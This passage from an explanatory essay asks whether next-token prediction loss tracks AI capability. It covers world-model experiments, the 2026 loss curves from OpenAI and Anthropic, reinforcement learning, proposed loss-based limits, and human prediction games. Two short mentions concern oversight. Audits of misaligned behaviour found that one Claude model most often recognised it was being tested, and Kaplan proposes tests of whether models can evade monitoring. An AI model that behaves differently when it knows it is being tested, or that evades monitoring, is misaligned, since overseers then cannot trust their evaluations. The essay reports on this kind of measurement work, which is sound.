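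| Training routes | Consistency score (1 is perfect) | Valid rides, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides would include at least one. About the same share of rides failed, so almost any detour seems to have made this network fail.

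Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. Even the map from the random-wandering network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors in the routes did not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction looked far more like Manhattan.

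### A good map, badly used

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the network trained on random walks. At 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the network output the correct move from the new position in more than half of the trials. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. When they erased this "goal compass", the network's moves remained legal, but it became much worse at reaching distant places.

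According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors occur when the network fails to track its position. It represents over 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their codes overlap. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the origin and destination were also typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens. The code for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there.

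Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harder detour test, which forced the network to take the turns to which it assigned the lowest probability, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

The reply also holds for only one of the three networks. The shortest-path network learned from its training routes to give excellent directions, but it did not learn a usable map. Only 12.7% of its intersections passed the test, compared with 99.6% in the random-wandering network, and it completed none of the harder detour rides.

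Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks on the random-wandering data to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, and obtained a more consistent map. But when Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, the extra objective raised success on the harder detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%, a much smaller difference than the choice of routes made.

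### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in the early seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained these paths by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, which served as tokens, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

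The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its force predictions were poor, though they should have been accurate if the network already used Newton's law to predict orbits.

In a larger version of the test, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula matching the network's answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the answers came instead from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law on all five samples.

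The test may be flawed because the force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit and so can't be inferred from it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions depend on both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/e^r, was again wrong.

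### Kepler's rule or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts with a random internal code, so the network has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The published network had learned this only roughly. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit from its codes, they got a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly apply a law about distance.

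They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, for single planets orbiting one star. Adding noise to the inputs taught the networks to recover from small errors. The researchers then varied how many past positions a network could use, and measured how accurately a linear probe could read different quantities from its activations (1 is perfect):

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
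|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

A network given 100 of a planet's positions can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, as Kepler might have. Two positions are too few to fit the ellipse well, so a network given only two computes the star's gravitational pull instead, as Newton would have.

The network that fitted ellipses learned the less general rule but predicted better, because using many positions averages out the noise. Choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore mean rejecting the one that encodes the force more accurately. This is a stronger example than the one in the previous section, where networks with the same loss differed internally.

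Newton's law implies that a single planet moves in an ellipse, so fitting an ellipse isn't a mistake. The two rules give the same predictions on all of this data, but would give different ones if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network could handle such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. They also checked only whether the network encodes the force, which is a weaker test than fine-tuning the network to apply it.

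### Why the results differ

The taxi study proves a result relevant to all these cases. If a model correctly identifies the possible next moves in every position that can arise, it must have recovered the whole system of positions and moves. The guarantee is much weaker if the model is almost always right rather than always right.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to illustrate how a model can predict well without tracking the state of the game. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs and a model always gives every column a probability of 1/7. The model ignores the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end of the game. If the players choose columns at random, its loss is also close to the lowest possible.

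The taxi network's errors are similarly easy to miss. The positions that cause the most trouble, those late in a ride and far from the destination, made up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides. If the loss on each prediction there were 2 bits higher, the average loss on ordinary rides would rise by only 0.002 bits. In the long test rides, such positions made up 5.4% of the total, so a low loss on ordinary rides would be a poor guide to performance on the long ones.

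This explains much of the difference between the experiments. On the 113-hour clock, the held-out sums covered every case the training set left out, so a wrong rule would have produced errors on them. Random taxi routes pass through many awkward positions that shortest routes don't, so a network can predict shortest routes well without learning how to recover from a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello when they compared two of the original networks, one trained on championship games and one on artificially generated games. The two scored about equally on the standard tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the network trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

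Next-move prediction also rewards a network only for distinctions that help predict later moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network gives similar codes to intersections with the same legal turns. But that network also has an accurate map, and the grouping makes its errors less harmful because a taxi that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn.

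The studies also use different tests of whether a network has found the rule. The evidence that the Othello network represents the board comes from reading and editing its activations. The planetary study tests whether a network applies what it has learned to a new task after seeing a few examples. A network could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

Results on new tasks are mixed. In one Othello test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 100 examples in which every board had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. By this measure, a transformer trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one. But in a separate test with ordinary questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the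 untrained one 75.4%. Learning to predict moves had taught the transformer something useful about the board, even if it did not rely on the board for every new task.

### Does broad training data settle the rule?

A defender of loss can reply that these networks were trained only on orbits, which can be predicted with ellipses and without the law of gravity. A large language model trained on the web also has to predict text about tides, satellites and falling apples. The law of gravity covers all of these in fewer bits than a separate trick for each, so training should favor learning the law when the network's size is limited.

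The taxi and Othello results support part of this reply, since more varied data from one world led to a better model of that world. The taxi comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the random-wandering set had 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path set and its network was much larger. But these differences in size are unlikely to fully explain the result. The set with simulated traffic had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path set and trained a network as large as the random-wandering one, yet that network handled detours no better than the shortest-path network.

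Varied training data helps a network learn the rule only if the data includes cases where the shortcut fails. Ten million solar systems vary, but every planet in them follows an ellipse, so a network could predict the orbits without learning about forces. Adding ten million more such systems would not change that.

The bolder part of the reply is that training a network on many different subjects together leads it to learn the rules they share. None of these experiments tests this directly. The closest evidence comes from general-purpose language models, which were trained on text about gravity and many other subjects.

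Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. The researchers then checked whether each model accepted the same further clues after two different clue lists that left the same arrangements possible. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.21 and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. Broad training had produced correct answers without a consistent way of tracking which arrangements were still possible, even though there were only six to begin with.

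The planetary study includes a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest of the forces. The prompt said the data came from a planet orbiting the sun, but not that the values to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the three models' answers led to Newton's law. All three could presumably have stated the law if asked, so they failed to recognise that it applied.

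In a harder test, described in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro 30 years of simulated observations of the sun and a Mars-like planet, disguised as measurements from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes it had considered combinations of circles, including one equivalent to planets circling the sun, but had not found that the orbits were ellipses. This was a single trial with a deliberately misleading description, and Panchekha concedes that hiding that the measurements were spherical may have made the task too hard.

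These results count against the idea that broad training automatically leads a model to use the right rule wherever it applies. They are weak evidence about how much breadth helps, because nobody compared each model with an otherwise identical one trained on narrower data. The models are also old, and all had post-training, so their failures can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

A direct test would be to train two identical networks, one on orbits alone and the other on orbits mixed with falling objects, tides and spacecraft firing their engines. Fine-tuning both to output forces would show whether the second network had learned, from the wider range of problems, a law that isn't needed to predict orbits alone.

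## The loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the controlled experiments described so far used models with at most a few billion parameters. The companies with the most capable models had kept their loss figures secret, because competitors can tell from a loss curve how well a company's pretraining is going. Pachocki nevertheless published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve on 4 December. With these two records, researchers can compare loss with capability in some of the largest models over almost four years.

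### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki argues that the various techniques in an AI system mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. From outside, the system may still look like older software, with a separate technique behind each ability. If Pachocki is right, anyone who wants to follow progress in AI should follow progress in compression.

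He also has practical reasons for preferring loss to benchmarks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. Loss covers many abilities in a single number, and it doesn't reach a maximum as quickly as exam scores do. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning.

These are some of the losses on OpenAI's private code, in nats per token:

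| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

If GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra split the code into the same tokens, the newer model could compress it into a file about 16% smaller than GPT-4 could. Most of that improvement is recent. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years later, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

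Pachocki matches abilities to points on this scale. A model at about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. The range comes from extrapolating recent progress. Perplexity reaches 2 in this range, which means the model is as uncertain about each token as about a coin toss, but no theory gives that value any special meaning. Researchers have so far matched capabilities to losses only in hindsight, and in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

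Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the measure, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- It is difficult to compare different companies' figures.
- Loss is remote from the tests that developers can act on. A figure of 0.76 doesn't tell them whether a model can break into a computer network.
- Loss leaves out whatever a model gains after pretraining.
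- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code.

The unknown floor makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. If the floor is 0.50, going from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the loss that a better model could still avoid. If the floor is 0.65, the same step would remove 55% of it, and further pretraining could lower the loss on this text only slightly.

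### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because only a few models came after February 2026. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

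At the new rate, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

This acceleration is surprising because, under the power laws found in scaling research, steady growth in compute should reduce the loss ever more slowly as it approaches its floor. Either OpenAI increased the size of its training runs much faster than before, or its methods improved, or the test makes the recent models look better than they are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute instead of dates, which would help to separate these explanations.

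The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could apply all of that research and then use its spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

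In OpenAI's record, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which the company had released the year before. The first part of the rapid fall therefore only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached with a larger model. This fits gw's account well.

Anthropic's curve can be compared with OpenAI's only in shape, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss fell about 6% a year between March 2023, when Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279. In 2026 it fell at a rate of about 17% a year, from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The fall was smaller among released models, of which Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest loss, 0.237.

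According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a backlog to clear, but a second cause, such as AI systems speeding up the research, could also be at work in both companies.

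### Doubts about the test text

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. One of his objections, which Ivanov discusses, is that the test consists of program code. Developers have emphasized code more in training their recent models, so the loss on code could fall quickly without a similar improvement on other text. Raschka's remarks make this somewhat more plausible. He cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous choices that may still improve pretraining, and changing that amount would directly affect the results of OpenAI's test.

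Ivanov replies that the choice of text made little difference in his comparison of open models. This suggests that code is a reasonable test in general, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI changed its training mix in early 2026, since other companies' models could give similar results on every kind of text even if it had. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing the same models' losses on recent prose. Anthropic's curve, measured on different data, is weak evidence that at least some of the 2026 improvement is general.

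OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. This affects comparisons between its models less than it affects any single figure, because every model is tested on the same text, and an unusually difficult sample would raise all of their losses. A small sample could still contain too much of one kind of code, such as code that uses a programming framework only the recent models predict well. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but accepts that it could be.

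The tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 may also distort the curve. But it cannot explain a sudden fall in 2026 unless OpenAI has since made another tokeniser change with the opposite effect.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan's main objection would stand even if all of OpenAI's measurements were perfect. He compares base-model losses with the finished models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

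| Model | Loss on its developer's own text | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models of this kind. The difference in training raised the score by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. The three Claude models have the same loss, but their scores span 10.5 points. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

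GPT-4.5 is the stronger counterexample to the idea that lower loss means greater capability. It had a clearly lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model from early 2025, but scored 12 points lower.

In the same table, GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, which supports the link between lower loss and greater capability. These two models are the fairest pair for judging pretraining because they are the only ones in the table that OpenAI did not train to reason at length. Their post-training was not identical, though, and that may account for some of the 10 points.

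Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit. A model with a low loss will be fairly capable after ordinary post-training, but its loss doesn't limit how much heavy reinforcement learning could improve it. The lower limit assumes ordinary post-training because a base model may not even answer a question.

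Anthropic's figures for 2026 look much kinder to loss than the earlier ones:

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

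Across these seven models, the correlation between loss and score is about −0.95, as strong as any that Huang and colleagues found among public models. A drop of 0.01 in loss goes with a gain of about 5.6 points in score. The models with lower loss rank higher by score, except that the unreleased August model had both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5.

Seven models from one company are a small sample, and Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training over the same months, which would raise the later models' scores whatever their loss. But the contrast with the three Sonnet models shows that loss tracks scores well when a company improves pretraining and post-training together, but not when only post-training changes. At the 2026 rate, the 10.5-point difference between the first and last Sonnet models would correspond to a drop in loss of 0.019, which is three quarters of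 the difference in loss between Fable 5 and Anthropic's best unreleased model.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers measure a base model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, but the loss might hardly move even if they measured it again afterwards.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the choices that led to correct answers. Suppose a correct solution takes 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them routine, and depends on ten decisions, such as which substitution to try. A base model that gets each decision right 74% of the time solves the problem in about 5% of attempts, because 0.74^10 is 0.049. If training raises each probability to 95%, the success rate becomes about 60%.

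On the text of a correct solution, this improvement lowers the loss by 0.36 bits at each decision, or 3.6 bits altogether. Averaged over 2,000 tokens, that is 0.0018 bits per token, or about 0.0012 nats. The difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's code was more than twenty times as large. So the trained model would solve twelve times as many problems of this kind, while its loss on their solutions would be almost unchanged. Its loss on ordinary text might even rise, because this training doesn't reward a model for imitating ordinary text.

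Reinforcement learning also trains reasoning models to work through a problem in their output, trying an approach and starting again if it fails. People rarely publish their failed attempts along with their solutions, so a base model that predicts published text accurately is unlikely to write this way. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens on a question that a base model would answer at once, and those tokens give it more computation to find the answer.

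### Does post-training add ability or draw it out?

Pachocki's view that later methods harness an existing intelligence implies that the base model already had the ability. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. Kaplan instead writes that reinforcement learning *teaches* models to solve science problems and write code.

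These descriptions are harder to tell apart than they seem, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible sequence of tokens. A base model could therefore already write any correct proof. If any chance of success counted as having an ability, reinforcement learning could never add one. Nobody would say that a model has an ability if it succeeds once in 10^100 attempts, so it is more useful to ask how often the base model succeeded before reinforcement learning.

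The answer matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen a success only after the model has produced one. In the example above, a base model that was right at 74% of the decisions solved the problem in one attempt out of twenty, which is often enough for the training to learn from. At 50% per decision, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and at 25%, about once in a million. A developer can run a thousand attempts at a problem, but not a million at each of many thousands of problems. A better base model can therefore learn from problems that a worse one would never solve in the attempts available. This supports Pachocki's view that pretraining comes first.

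However, the limit can move during training. Practice on easier problems may raise the probability of each correct decision until the model starts to solve harder ones. After many such rounds, a model may regularly solve problems that its base model would in practice never have solved, and it is a stretch to describe that as "drawing out" an ability.

Some experiments described earlier support the idea that pretraining sets limits. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning revealed some skill in models that still scored at chance. When Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to mixture-of-experts models, all the scores rose, but the models with too many experts remained behind.

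The cleanest test would be to give several base models with different losses the same post-training. Anthropic's figures include one small comparison of this kind, between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which were post-trained in the same batch. Fable 5.2 had a loss 0.006 lower and scored 2 points higher. Two smaller models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, were also in the batch. In automated audits of all four for misaligned behaviour, scores improved with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan suggests that stronger base models generalise better from the same alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested.

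Even if a better base model always helps, post-training may still be able to improve existing ones a great deal. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, though they are unsure how much future progress depends on better pretraining. Nobody has shown that what they forecast is possible. If they are right, loss would be a poor guide to what a finished model can do, even if Pachocki is correct about where the intelligence comes from. Ivanov estimates that open models gain about 7 index points a year at fixed loss, which suggests that post-training is still producing improvements.

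### Why the capability indices show no matching break

OpenAI's loss record has a break in February 2026. METR found no matching break in OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index or on its own METR Capability Index, though one would be expected if loss and capability moved together.

Growth in the indices had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90%, and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of posts still being added to in late 2026, breaks the trend down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores roughly doubled their rate of improvement only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this is because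 Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

METR also detected Anthropic's acceleration, estimating that its AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of the gain, but cited no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist objects that people did not give this explanation for OpenAI's very similar acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were much weaker. If reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, they are further examples of large gains that loss doesn't measure.

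In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell quickly, but its scores did not rise any faster. On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note, "Possible explanation for trend-break discrepancies", which Techkoll describes. They suggest that a model's score depends on both the quality of its base model, which loss measures, and how efficiently it uses many output tokens. That efficiency can improve while the loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so either kind of progress raises a model's score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

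On this account, better use of tokens could have driven OpenAI's scores in 2024 and 2025. If gains from better token use then slowed in 2026 as the base models began to improve faster, the scores could have continued on much the same trend. METR published the note as unfinished work, with less review than its research reports.

OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which fits the hypothesis that loss mainly tracks what a model can do without extra tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the break should appear in tests that forbid written reasoning, and someone could check this by running the same OpenAI models on them.

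Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, loss fell by 0.141, about five times as much. At the same ratio of points to loss, better pretraining alone should have added roughly 50 points, but the score rose by only 27.

The METR hypothesis could account for part of the shortfall if a better base model and better use of tokens partly substitute for each other. A model that can already reason its way to an answer gains less from being able to guess it immediately. Ord's objection could also explain the shortfall, since a fall in loss that was partly specific to code would add less to an index covering many subjects. The exchange rate also comes from a single pair of models, and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant as scores rise. The data published so far can't distinguish between these possibilities.

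### Loss as a basis for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For a common limit to work, the measurements behind it must put different companies' models in roughly the right order of capability. Researchers inside one company can tolerate exceptions to that order because they know how they trained each model.

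A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A limit could also change the relation between loss and capability that it depends on. Kaplan expects developers who reach the limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which would make their products more capable with no change in loss.

Different tokenisers are a simpler obstacle. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to adjust for. Larsen and colleagues likewise think a third party could put together a shared test set without much difficulty. Critics also note that a developer can change its reported loss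 without changing what its finished model can do.

Limiting loss does have an advantage over the usual approach of limiting training compute, because a better algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations to identify the most advanced models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some of the most capable. Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so much that pretraining loss is now a far better indicator of a model's capability than total training compute.

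Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

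## Is prediction the same thing as intelligence? Human predictors and rival definitions

Nearly all the evidence so far compares one model with another. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) instead compared people with language models in two online games, and the people did worse in both. If prediction and intelligence were the same thing, we would expect people who can follow a plot and keep an argument straight to predict text better than an early language model that can do neither.

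### People at the prediction game

In the first game, a player worked through a random passage of web text, guessing the most likely next token each time and then seeing the right one. Sixty people, some from the researchers' lab and others from a Facebook group, were paid $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and even a version of GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

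Some of the gap comes from the tokens, because people aren't used to reading word fragments. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it is unclear how much the fragments mattered.

The second game estimated people's perplexity, which is harder because nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible next tokens. Players saw up to 120 tokens of a passage and two candidates for the next one. One was the actual next token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%.

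Comparisons like these are enough to work out a probability. Suppose only three tokens were possible, and a player thought the second was half as likely as the real one and the third a quarter as likely. The player's probability for the real token must then be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. In general,

p(real token) = 1 / Σ r(x)

where r(x) is how many times as likely as the real token the player thinks token x is, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated the sum from about ten tokens per passage. They drew these from GPT-2 small, which mostly proposes plausible tokens, and divided each ratio by GPT-2's probability of drawing that token, so that frequent draws did not count too much. They also adjusted the scoring so that players would gain nothing by guessing which candidate looked machine-made. The human loss was the average over 120 passages.

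People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, but the estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Using so few sampled tokens makes any predictor look better than it is. But some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, both of which raise the estimate. Someone who says 99% but is right only 90% of the time has an average loss of 0.68 bits per answer, compared with 0.47 if they had said 90%. Poor calibration can't explain the result of the first game, though, because that game asked only for a best guess.

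Older experiments seem to show humans predicting better. In 1950 Shannon had people guess text letter by letter and estimated its entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, puts the true figure near 1 and adds about 0.25 for the capitals and punctuation that Shannon left out. The older and newer results may not conflict. The small GPT-Neo model has a loss of about 4.9 bits per token on held-out text, which is roughly 1.2 bits per character if a token averages four characters, already within Shannon's range.

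Branwen's essay put human loss at about 0.7 and attributed the gap between that and GPT-3's loss to a list of things the model did not yet understand. If the results of the prediction games are accurate, human loss is higher than 0.7, and models reached a lower loss than humans before they could do most of what was on the list.

Better writers can be worse predictors because a writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones. Shlegeris and colleagues add that much of what helps with guessing the next token has no effect on whether a text makes sense. In Sutskever's detective novel, a reader who has solved the murder lowers their total loss by about three bits on the culprit's name. A model that can't identify the culprit, but predicts each of the last 1,000 tokens 0.1 bits better, lowers its total loss by 100 bits.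 *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may also outpredict people by storing more general knowledge than people can, and that a better predictor may still be poor at planning.

We therefore cannot use loss to rank a person against a model. We may still be able to use it to rank models of the same kind. Two transformers trained on similar text both lower their loss by learning easy patterns such as word frequencies and common phrases, so any remaining difference in loss is more likely to involve something harder.

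Better models match people more closely on some measures of prediction and less closely on others, so there may be no single human standard for them to approach. People read unexpected words more slowly, and *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites several studies in which larger models with lower perplexity predicted reading times worse. But when people finish a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", larger models match their answers better, according to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026). *Clozing the Gap* (2026) suggests that such differences arise because one considered answer per person doesn't capture the rapid, graded expectations that people form while reading.

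### Intelligence as achieving goals

Whether the games refute the idea that prediction is intelligence depends on what one means by intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the definition that Huang and colleagues later borrowed, an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

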